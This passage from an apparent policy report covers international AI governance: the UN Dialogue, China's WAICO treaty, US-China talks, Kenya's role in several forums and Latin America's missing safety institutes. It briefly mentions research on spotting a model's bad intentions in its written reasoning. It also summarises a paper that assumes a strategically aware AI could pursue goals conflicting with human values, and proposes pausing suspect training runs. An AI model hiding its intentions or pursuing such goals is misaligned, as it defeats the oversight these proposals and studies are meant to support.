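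Their second objection is that the United States stayed outside or on the edge of the Dialogue, which they describe as an important political signal because its policies often shape those of smaller allies. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, did speak in Geneva about adoption and economic growth. But the United States had already voted against the Panel and called both bodies an overreach, and sending an adviser commits it to very little.

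Aneja and Gupta also reject an assumption they find throughout the UN's work on technology, that more access to AI is always good and that a country without it has a deficit to fill. This assumption leaves out who profits when AI spreads and whether AI works in development projects at all. The co-chairs' phrase about capacity and the Panel's finding that access alone does not bring equal benefits both answer part of this criticism. But both treat wider use of AI as the goal, so neither helps a finance ministry choose between a chatbot and 200 more nurses.

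The best reply to the objection that the Dialogue lacks power is that a stronger forum was not available. Chesterman was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI when governments discussed the matter at the UN in 2024. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he recalls that they lacked both the will and the money for an ambitious institution. He also points out that a few companies decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards, while states still control markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. A Dialogue with the power to bind states would probably have been much smaller, and might well have excluded both countries where most frontier developers are based.

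Some of Aneja and Gupta's proposals do not require such power. They suggest the Dialogue could give governments practical tools, including standards for buying AI, disclosure rules for developers and systems for reporting incidents. If forty health ministries put the same language-testing clause in their contracts, a supplier would have a commercial reason to run the tests. This would need no treaty, and the United States could not block it. Aneja and Gupta also propose permanent regional meetings with their own budgets, so that evidence comes from the places where people use the systems. The Dialogue's second session could start on a model contract clause, since governments can copy it.

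### What WAICO's founding agreement contains

China chose to create a separate, treaty-based organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article.

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes. Its members are to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The organisation deals only with civilian AI.

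Judging by its list of functions, WAICO's main work will be to run a platform that matches countries needing AI with countries supplying it, help members build capacity, encourage open-source software and scientific cooperation, and coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to support the UN's work on AI. None of the listed functions is to test models, set limits on dangerous capabilities or collect incident reports. Members could still take up these tasks under the heading of risk or standards, but WAICO so far has no mechanism for pursuing its stated aim of safety.

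WAICO's two organs are a Council of all members, which makes decisions, and a secretariat, which carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to decide anything, and they are supposed to reach consensus. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could then carry a decision.

Each member pays a yearly contribution on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of payment and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. Any state may apply to join. The text sets no conditions for applicants, and the Council decides on each application. A member can leave with a year's notice.

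### Who has signed

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six signed through their embassies in Beijing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 states that had signed by then, including Kenya, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. By 9 November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

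Of the 37 signatories, 34 belong to the global majority, or 33 without China. The exceptions are Russia, Belarus and Serbia. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half of the world's people. The true share is closer to two-fifths, and China accounts for more than 40 per cent of the signatories' combined population. The signatories still have well over twice the population of the institute network's members.

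India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not signed the WAICO agreement. Of the nine global-majority states that signed at Bletchley, at the ministers' meeting in Seoul and in New Delhi, only Indonesia and Kenya have signed it. South Africa, Pakistan and Vietnam signed it although they are not on the New Delhi list. WAICO has therefore attracted some states that stayed outside the summits' declarations, but it does not represent the global majority as a whole.

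Once signed, the agreement still needs three ratifications to enter into force, a very low number for a body that aims to be worldwide. China and Russia account for two of the three. China's legislature ratified on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

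The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but possibly with very few members. Magliveras warns that in a Council of three, two members would form a quorum and a single vote could settle a matter. (The other member present would have to abstain, since one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds.) He thinks the organisation's future will be in doubt if few others ratify.

### Help for developing countries, or Chinese standards

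At the launch, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat who told Reuters that China has been making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI capacity.

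The case for joining WAICO rests on what China can supply. Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download for free, and officials in Beijing describe these as a public good. For a university in Lusaka that cannot afford American subscriptions, a free model and a training course are more useful than an invitation to discuss frontier risk. WAICO also gives its members equal votes and spends its time on their most common request, help with building AI capacity.

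Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion a week after the signing, in which unnamed speakers called WAICO an "optics exercise" without clear commitments. Some thought China had helped other countries more through open models than through diplomacy, which suggests that a state could get most of that help without joining. The speakers also said that few African states had signed, but ten of the first 29 signatories were African, as were three of the next eight.

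SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards in practice. SESEC has an interest in the answer because European standards compete with Chinese ones, but its concern is plausible. For example, Zambia's health ministry might use the matching platform to find software that reads chest X-rays. A Chinese company could supply it, train the staff and set up the records in its own format. If the ministry later required a second system to work with the first, the Chinese format would become a de facto standard without any vote in the Council.

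American and European suppliers gain influence in the same way, and the US government openly promotes American values in the institute network. The concern about WAICO is therefore more that one member would dominate it than that China would behave unusually. China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters, ratified first and is by far its largest developer of AI. Other members could outvote China, but most of them would be voting against the country they had joined to get help from.

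China is also promoting its model-testing methods elsewhere. At an ITU summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. A country that accepts both Chinese models and Chinese tests would be relying on one state to supply the models and to check them.

Trade law could eventually give WAICO's standards legal weight, even for WTO members that had never joined WAICO, if WTO judges accepted it as an international standardising body. WAICO may have a better claim to that status than the institute network because it is open to every state in principle, although the judges might ask whether the Council's approval of new members is a formality. Such legal weight is a distant prospect, since WAICO has issued no standards and its task is to coordinate them.

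WAICO has done too little so far to settle the argument. In August SESEC reported that it was still working out its leadership and governance, and in November the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about getting it running. WAICO's first budget and projects will be better evidence than its list of aims. A fund that members could spend with any supplier would support the Chinese account, while projects tied to Chinese companies would support the sceptics.

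### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Nearly every state can now attend at least one international AI forum, but the United States and China have also begun to deal with each other directly. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese side said AI should remain "always under human control".

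Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so the two governments have settled much less than the headlines suggest. The talks still matter because WAICO cannot address military AI, and the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power.

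An agreement between the two countries could help everyone. If one warned the other about a dangerous system, that might stop it before it spread, making people in Nairobi safer even though they weren't consulted. But an agreement could also hurt countries that had no say in it. If the two governments decided that models above a certain level of ability were too dangerous to publish, a clinic that relies on free Chinese models would stop getting better ones. They might have a good reason, but neither government would have had to consider the clinic's loss.

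The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it between themselves, then took it to a wider group of states in Geneva. Mexico and others won changes there, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. They had leverage because the treaty was useless unless countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them. The United States and China can do much more on their own with frontier AI, since they can restrict most of the leading models without the agreement of countries such as Mexico or Kenya. But they would need other countries' help against misuse, for example to trace scam centres or to stop attackers from renting servers abroad.

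Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants doubted that the UN would produce much of substance unless the two powers cooperated on specific problems. One participant compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor. Countries outside the talks may find the Dialogue most useful for publicly asking both governments what they have agreed, and for requesting that incident warnings go to every state whose hospitals and banks use the affected model.

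### Kenya in several forums at once

Kenya takes part in more of these forums than almost any other African country. It signed the summit declarations at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, and it is the only member of the institute network to have signed the WAICO agreement, which it did on the first day. France also included Kenya as a partner country at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026. No Kenyan sits on the UN Panel, although the country's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, served on the advisory body that proposed it.

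The most obvious gain is a choice of partners. Kenya can ask China for free models and training, Britain for advice on testing and the UN for evidence, and can tell each of them what the others have offered. It can also carry knowledge between groups that seldom meet. In the network's joint exercises, Kenyan reviewers have learned how an automatic judge misreads Kiswahili, and no other WAICO signatory has had the same practice. Kenya could draw on this to propose in WAICO's Council that every system on the matching platform come with test results in the buyer's main languages, which would add a specific requirement to WAICO's general clause on safety.

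Signing with China has not visibly kept states from working with American partners. Kenya issued a joint declaration with Anthropic two months after the ceremony in Shanghai. Other states are also maintaining ties with both countries. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

The arrangement could become harder to maintain. Institutes in the network already have reasons not to share sensitive test results, and a member that also belongs to a Chinese-led organisation gives them another. Kenya could also face two sets of technical standards, one from each side, and a Nairobi company that wanted to sell to both sides would have to comply with both sets.

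Staff time is the more immediate constraint. In July 2026, the Dialogue met in Geneva, the institute network in Seoul and WAICO's founders in Shanghai. Each meeting needs someone who has read the drafts, and an official who spends the month travelling cannot also do domestic work such as checking a hospital's chatbot. Money is less of a worry, because WAICO's contributions follow ability to pay and the UN Dialogue charges no separate fee.

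Kenya could share the burden with its neighbours. Tanzania has also signed the WAICO agreement, and Ethiopia and Uganda each have a national on the UN Panel. East African governments could agree on who follows which forum and exchange notes, much as EU states do for their shared seat in the institute network.

Timing matters most at WAICO, because its Council still has to adopt its rules of procedure, financial regulations and scale of contributions. Presumably only states that have ratified will be able to vote on them, and China and Russia are ready to vote. If Kenya ratifies after the rules are adopted, it will have joined another organisation whose working methods other states wrote.

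## Latin America's position

No Latin American government belongs to the institute network or has a laboratory for testing AI models, although Brazil, Chile and Mexico signed early summit texts. In early December 2026, Brazil's safety institute was still a plan, and no other government in the region appeared to be running one.

No Latin American government signed the leaders' text in Seoul from which the network grew, and none seems to have asked to join since. Most were putting their effort into their own regional process on AI ethics. Not having a laboratory does not explain their absence, since Kenya joined the network without one.

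### Three years of regional summits

Ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, with support from UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF. In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), they complained that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in global technology governance. They also wanted the region's people to take part in research, not just supply raw data and low-paid labelling. They set up a Chile-led working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council.

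The ministers adopted the general principles of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which include safety and security. They agreed to study whether they needed new laws, but made no plans to test models. Working with UNESCO also influenced what they did next. Governments use its main tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, to examine their own laws, skills and institutions. According to Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), at least 14 countries and territories in the region have completed the assessment. These assessments took a lot of work, but they don't cover the imported models that a safety institute would assess.

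In August 2024, ministers and officials from 17 countries met in Cartagena, Colombia. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), they agreed to seek coordinated positions in international AI forums and to exchange good practice on building advanced and general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese. The commitment on models comes closer to frontier AI than anything in the Santiago text, but it does not cover testing. Mexico, the region's second-largest economy, is not among the 17 countries.

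At the next meeting, in Montevideo that October, the ministers approved a regional roadmap, made the summit an annual event and asked Uruguay to take over the working group from Chile. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), which records these decisions, they stressed each country's right to set its own policies but did not mention the intergovernmental council that the group had to prepare.

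The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) lists 11 products under five headings: regulation, skills, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. Most are studies, guides or workshops that the governments planned to finish within 12 months. None of the 11 deals with frontier models or safety testing. In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2025) praises the roadmap's practical approach but says it does not address AI safety.

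That criticism depends partly on what counts as an AI risk. The African Union would include several of the roadmap's subjects, such as disinformation, discrimination in policing and data centres' water use. Some of the roadmap's products, such as a study of how countries could share high-performance computers, would also help a future institute. But nothing in the roadmap would give a government the means to examine a model before its ministries buy it.

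The 20 countries at Montevideo unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024). The annual summit was not held in 2025 and next took place in June 2026. In the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), the ministers approved a second roadmap with the same five headings as the first, made the working group permanent and promised again to meet every year. The planned products include a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI, a playbook for responding quickly to incidents, an online course on gender and a standard for data infrastructure. The announced products do not include testing of AI models.

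Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning in Uruguay, told SciDev.Net (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, 2026) that the word "sovereignty" is missing from the new agreement. The ministers had used it in Montevideo when they described the first roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty. Lecumberry welcomed the work on disinformation, but Luciana Benotti, who researches language models in Argentina, pointed out that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false output. The new specialists will therefore depend mostly on human fact-checkers and good procedures.

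The most specific regional proposal on safety came from outside government. Before the first UN Dialogue in Geneva, the ethics organisation Globethics collected contributions from 30 civil society groups and academic institutions. Some of these contributors met in Santo Domingo the day before the ministers' summit. Their paper calls for a regional capacity to test, evaluate and certify AI. This would include data broken down by language and gender, and audit laboratories whose results all the countries would recognise. The contributors want these laboratories to cooperate with the institute network. They put present harms first but do not want governments to neglect frontier models or AI agents.

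Eighteen organisations endorsed the final paper, including CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. The paper gives governments a usable proposal, but none of them has to act on it. Latin American diplomats who want a seat in the network still have no instruction from their ministers to seek one.

### Negotiating a treaty without joining it

Five Latin American governments helped negotiate the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI. A notice from the Council's treaty office (2025) lists Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay among the non-members that took part in the drafting. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the European Union. The convention requires the states that join to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

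The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and Okolo and Raji found that none of the five had signed by July 2025. On 2 September 2025, Uruguay became the first Latin American country to sign (Council of Europe, 2025). It was still the only Latin American signatory in late October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the European Union as having signed.

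There seems to be no published evidence that any of the five changed the text. GPPi, a think tank in Berlin, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the discussions. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* reaches the same conclusion and reports that the drafting committee excluded non-governmental organisations at the United States' request.

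The main dispute was over private companies. The Council of Europe wanted the treaty to cover them, while the United States and other observer states wanted to limit it to public bodies and let each country opt in for companies, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. Under the compromise, every party must address the risks companies create, but it can choose how. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The non-European side therefore won much of what it wanted, although the positions of the five Latin American delegations are not on record. The choice matters to Uruguay because foreign companies supply most of the AI Uruguayans use.

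The convention is not yet in force. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, explains that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Only the European Union, which is not a Council of Europe member, has ratified it. Signing is much easier than ratifying. It brings a government some credit for supporting human rights and carries a light legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru have not even signed.

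Distance from Europe is unlikely to explain why the four governments have not joined the Council of Europe's AI convention, since Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay had all joined its older convention on data protection. The four may simply be waiting, which has had little effect on them so far. That will change once the AI convention is in force, because a conference of the parties will then interpret it and monitor how countries apply it. A state that helped draft the convention but never joined would leave that work to others. Countries that did not negotiate may also be able to join, so Brazil or Chile could still join before Mexico does.

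### Brazil, Chile, Argentina and Paraguay

Brazil has come closest to founding an institute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, its government announced one that would focus on environmental uses of AI, but it has not opened. PL 2338, the AI bill still before the Chamber of Deputies, would not create it. The foreign policy think tank CEBRI and ITS Rio, both in Rio de Janeiro, have proposed their own version, an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute that would do technical work and advise the government but would not regulate companies.

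The proposed institute would suit Brazil, which mostly adopts frontier models built elsewhere. Its staff could test a foreign model in Portuguese and help a hospital find a good use for it. This combination might appeal to a finance ministry that would not pay for safety testing alone. But an institute that promotes AI has a reason to play down bad test results, so its testing and adoption teams would need separate managers. For now, the proposal has no legal mandate or budget. Brazil has also signed the WAICO agreement, which does not provide a testing laboratory.

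Chile has focused on building a model. CENIA coordinates LatamGPT, an open language model trained on regional texts in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, and the University of Tarapacá hosts the computers. CAF and Amazon's cloud business are among the funders. Local researchers can study an open model's internals, which they cannot do with the leading American systems. But there seem to be no published results from systematic safety tests of LatamGPT. CENIA could start at little expense by running the Portuguese prompts from MiJaBench, a Brazilian benchmark on hateful content.

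President Javier Milei's government in Argentina has taken the opposite approach to Brazil's. Levy Daniel says it has encouraged a lack of regulation to attract investors and become an "AI hub". The government does not appear to have proposed a safety institute, but its approach need not rule one out, since the United States also opposes heavy regulation and runs one of the largest. An institute that published test results could help Argentina attract cautious customers.

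Paraguay's reasons for voting with the United States against the UN Panel are unclear, although its government is close to the Trump administration. Paraguay has taken part in other UN work on AI, completing a UNESCO readiness assessment.

The vote also showed that the region's promise to coordinate had little effect. Paraguay opposed the Panel that Costa Rica had helped to create, although both countries had joined the Cartagena declaration 18 months before the vote.

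### What happens when governments change

Levy Daniel warns that a new administration may completely disregard what its predecessor agreed to, and that the regional declarations contain no mechanism to prevent this. Argentina is the clearest case. Its previous government issued recommendations for reliable AI in 2023, before Milei took office that December. The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention five months later, and Argentina has not signed it.

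However, Mexico's ruling party has stayed in power throughout, and Mexico has not signed either. Uruguay signed the treaty six months after left-wing President Yamandú Orsi took office in March 2025, replacing the centre-right government that had helped to negotiate it. One possible reason is that a digital government agency, AGESIC, handles much of the country's AI work, so a new president inherits officials who know the subject. Changes of government therefore endanger commitments most where only a minister's office supports them.

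Two more commitments face this problem. President Gabriel Boric attended the launch of LatamGPT near the end of his term, and José Antonio Kast succeeded him in March 2026. The model's files will survive, but updating the model requires funding every year. In Brazil, the government that takes office in January 2027 will decide whether to open the institute announced in Paris.

UNESCO and CAF act as the regional working group's technical secretariat and help pay for its projects, which gives its work some continuity when ministers leave. But they cannot make governments keep to a timetable, as the lack of a summit in 2025 shows.

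### Researchers without a laboratory

The largest group of AI safety researchers in the region, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, formed outside government. It has about 200 members and centres on the University of Buenos Aires. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo helped to found it. The Hub runs introductory courses and weekly workshops in which members rebuild recent safety experiments in code. A related programme, AISAR, gives students a mentor and a stipend for six months so they can produce a first research paper.

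The members work on many of the same questions as researchers at the leading companies. Some have studied whether people can detect a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Others work on debate, a method in which two models argue opposite sides so a weaker judge can decide between them. In one project, members are trying to make tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks more reliable, and in another they are looking for weaknesses in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence. A new government safety institute could use skills like these immediately.

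Much of this research starts at hackathons, events where teams build something in a few days. The results often appear as preprints or workshop papers, some written with established researchers abroad. A hackathon can show that an idea is promising, but it doesn't provide funding to repeat the experiment on newer models. No Latin American university appears to have a permanent laboratory for this kind of research. Brazil has a second centre of expertise at the Federal University of Goiás, which produced MiJaBench, but its strength is evaluating models in Portuguese.

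Foreign philanthropy pays for most AI safety work in Latin America. The main donor is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its grants for AI safety in the region probably total about $800,000, less than a tenth of what a typical institute in the network spent in one year. Smaller sums come from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. The region's national science councils fund AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety.

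Two well-known programmes have closed: Condor Camp, which Brazilians founded, and the AI Futures Fellowship at the university ITAM in Mexico City. The region's organisers had already cancelled some outreach after the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a large donor to the movement. The field is therefore exposed to decisions that a few donors make for reasons unrelated to Latin America.

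The source of the money also creates a political problem. A ministry that already suspects foreign influence may see an American-funded group as serving someone else's agenda, even if local researchers choose the projects. But without the donors, ministries would have far fewer trained people to hire. Domestic funding for even three or four permanent posts would help with both problems.

Latin America has about 8 per cent of the world's people but attracts only 1.12 per cent of global investment in AI, according to figures Globethics takes from CENIA's regional index. A good student in Buenos Aires can learn to test frontier models there but will usually have to go abroad to find paid work doing it, and many graduates will leave unless that changes.

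### What a joint seat would need

Levy Daniel argues that the institute network should let Latin America's regional initiatives take part, and suggests using those initiatives to develop a regional safety institute. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) recommends national or regional institutes. It also proposes a governance network modelled on the Pan American Health Organization, through which countries in the Americas share public health expertise. The European Union's seat in the institute network is a precedent for a joint Latin American seat.

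The working group on AI ethics is the obvious body to hold the seat, but it is not ready. Its members are national contact points, not testers, and unlike the European Commission, it has no staff or legal powers of its own. A company would share an unreleased model only with an organisation that can sign a contract, keep secrets and answer for a leak. The governments could give the working group a legal identity, or ask CAF to host a testing unit.

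The mandate would have to be narrow enough for governments that disagree about regulation to accept. Brazil and Argentina could both support a unit that tests models and publishes the results, as long as it had no power to ban anything. Each country would decide how to use the findings. The governments would also have to agree on one person to speak for them, which they did not manage to do over the UN Panel.

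A seat for every state in the region might be impossible. Cuba joined the Cartagena declaration, and US sanctions could lead American developers to refuse to share sensitive material with a body that includes Cuban officials. A group of willing states would be easier to form. Brazil, Chile and Uruguay would be good founding members, with membership open to the others. The group would need support from several current members of the institute network, probably including the United States.

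If the 20 countries that met in Montevideo split an institute's typical budget of $10 million a year equally, each would pay $500,000, which is a lot for the smallest of them. Brazil and Mexico produce more than half of the region's economic output, so they would pay most of the budget if contributions were based on national income, and they would probably want most of the influence in return.

The governments could start with much less. Eight testers, rented computing power and some travel would probably cost between $1 million and $2 million a year. Such a team could test released models in the region's languages, but not whether models help with biological weapons. The network needs tests in these languages because its ten-language exercise included neither Spanish nor Portuguese. A good first subject would be misleading answers in Spanish, which Levy Daniel mentions as a harm the region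 already faces.

A full institute modeled on the network's more established members would need 20 to 30 people. The groups in Buenos Aires and Goiás could supply some of them, and CENIA has engineers who know how to train a model. The governments would need to offer multi-year contracts to avoid losing staff to foreign laboratories. Letting staff work from existing universities would save money and make it harder for one new president to close the whole institute.

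A binding regional agreement is unlikely soon, according to *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute that drew on surveys and interviews with experts. The paper recommends starting with a shared classification of risks and a common system for reporting incidents, because neither requires governments to exchange sensitive details or computing power. The working group could begin with the disinformation specialists it is about to appoint. They will have to record incidents anyway, and could use the same form to report a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Spanish or Guaraní.

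## The case for taking part, and the objections

Better tests of chatbots in Spanish or Guaraní would help Latin American hospitals even if no official from the region attended another international meeting. A government needs a further reason to send people to the forums, and researchers have offered several: the country's own interest, the danger AI could pose to everyone, the knowledge the forums lack, and the legitimacy of the forums' decisions.

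### National interest

Levy Daniel made the case for Latin America in February 2025. She wrote that the international dialogues on AI safety are "still defining essential concepts and standards" that will directly affect the global majority, and that the region's own initiatives should therefore join them. Her argument needs four premises:

1. The forums have not yet settled the main concepts and standards.
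2. What they settle will affect countries that were absent.
3. A country that is present can change the result.
4. The gain is worth more than the money and staff time it costs.

She states the first two openly, takes the third for granted and does not discuss the fourth.

Most concepts and standards are still unsettled. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that the world has no common baselines or red lines for AI safety, and the institute network's joint guidance for outside testers is only a few months old. The case for taking part is weaker where decisions have moved out of the forums. The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so each company still sets its own, and delegates who come to a summit to discuss thresholds might not meet the people who set them.

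There is also good evidence that absent countries are affected, through products that companies release worldwide, laws that parliaments copy and, occasionally, trade rules. Levy Daniel gives an example from Costa Rica, where ChatGPT wrote an entire bill on AI. The bill requires developers to reduce bias and audit their algorithms, but gives no procedure for either. However, the most sudden effects of 2026 came from a government order rather than a forum. When the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models in June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access too, although the EU belongs to the institute network.

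### Whether a country in the room can change the outcome

The third premise matters most, because a country that cannot change anything could read the results without attending. It is also the hardest to check, because good evidence would be a delegation's written proposal and a later draft that adopts it, and governments seldom publish either. Four cases come closest to providing that evidence.

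| Case | What the global-majority country did | What changed | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on the Panel and Dialogue, 2025 | Costa Rica led the talks with Spain | Several drafts, with large changes between them | No record of who asked for each change |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | India hosted | The themes, the working groups and a company pledge on language tests | The turn away from safety began in Paris |
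| Network's test in ten languages | Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers | Reviewers corrected the automatic scores | Singapore built the tools |
| Network's test of AI agents | Kenya wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation | The test included those tasks | Other institutes ran the models |

The UN resolution has the best-documented history. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the president of the General Assembly chose the Spanish and Costa Rican ambassadors, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead the talks in November 2024. They issued a first draft in March 2025 and four revisions by July. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the May version, in which a committee of 20 would have appointed the Panel's 40 members. Member states would have nominated and elected half of the committee, and the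 Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that a June version limited the resolution to non-military AI.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has no appointment committee, and Guterres drew up the list of members himself. Small states therefore lost a committee they could have elected people to, but nobody has published who wanted it removed. The Group of 77 (2025) thanked the two ambassadors for their leadership in a "complex and evolving negotiation process". Costa Rica clearly had influence, because whoever leads such talks decides what goes into the next draft, but its influence was limited by the need to write what the others would accept.

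Kenya's part in the ten-language test was much smaller than its membership of the network suggests. Adan and colleagues examined who controlled each part of the exercise. Singapore ran both models on its own platform, wrote the guide for reviewers, built the calculator that produced the scores and led the analysis. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore's tools applied them. Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers, wrote the chapter about them and were credited as co-authors. Adan and colleagues classify this as "extractive collaboration".

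That label is a little harsh, since Kenya's reviewers found mistakes that the automatic judge had missed, though they worked within a list of harms drawn up by others. The inclusion of Kiswahili does not prove that Kenya's seat mattered, because the same test covered Farsi and Telugu, and neither Iran nor India belongs to the network. The later test of AI agents is better evidence, because the network's members used tasks that Kenyan researchers had written.

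Other claims of influence are too vague to check. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* credits India and the African Union with an active role in shaping the Paris summit's outcomes, but does not identify any clause that either of them changed.

In all four cases in the table, the country hosted, led the talks, reviewed answers or wrote tasks. There is no comparable evidence for governments that only attended and signed. A foreign ministry that wants influence should therefore find out what work it can take on before it asks to join.

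### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

Nobody appears to have measured what countries spend on taking part or what they gain from it, and the balance probably differs between forums. A written submission to the UN Dialogue takes an official a few days. Reviewing answers for a joint test takes several speakers of the language a few weeks, and they learn skills that a health ministry needs anyway. A full safety institute costs far more. Signing a voluntary declaration brings little benefit, so it would be hard to justify spending much on it.

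Some gains from attending a summit have little to do with its official text. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, told Fortune that behind the photo opportunities in New Delhi he saw "real hunger" among countries, companies and communities to build open and culturally tailored AI together. A small delegation might meet a partner there that it would not have found otherwise. India also attracted very large investment pledges. Most other hosts could not expect the same, however, and the companies might well have built their data centres without a summit.

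The case for taking part is most convincing for cheap tasks that overlap with work a government must do at home. Full-time summit diplomacy is hardest to justify for a country that does not yet test the AI its own ministries buy.

### Global risk

Levy Daniel asks what a country would gain from taking part, while Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, ask what the rest of the world would gain. They consider future AI that outperforms the best humans at high-level tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands its strategic situation, but pursues goals that conflict with human values. They assume that such a system could cause a global catastrophe. Most research on preventing one dealt with the United States, China and Europe, which they argue leaves a blind spot.

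The argument consists of four claims about how global-majority countries could matter. Most of the examples are from India and Singapore, so it covers far fewer countries than it may seem to.

Abungu and colleagues' first claim is about computing capacity. In 2023 India had 18 supercomputers under a public programme, the best of which ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there over ten years. Abungu and colleagues argued that developers could train models far from their headquarters, because training involves much less back-and-forth with users than running a finished model. They proposed that host countries require developers to report large training runs and to pause a run if a model shows both powerful abilities and signs of misalignment. Operators would have to know who their customers are, and inspectors could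 make random visits.

This claim has become stronger for a few countries but is still irrelevant to most. Reliance and Adani plan huge data centres in India, and in 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. But most of the world's AI computing power is still in the United States. The size needed has also grown since Abungu and colleagues treated 10 megawatts as enough for a data centre that could train the most capable models, and the largest sites now use many times that. A host country that set strict rules could also lose customers to a neighbour, or lose its supply of American chips.

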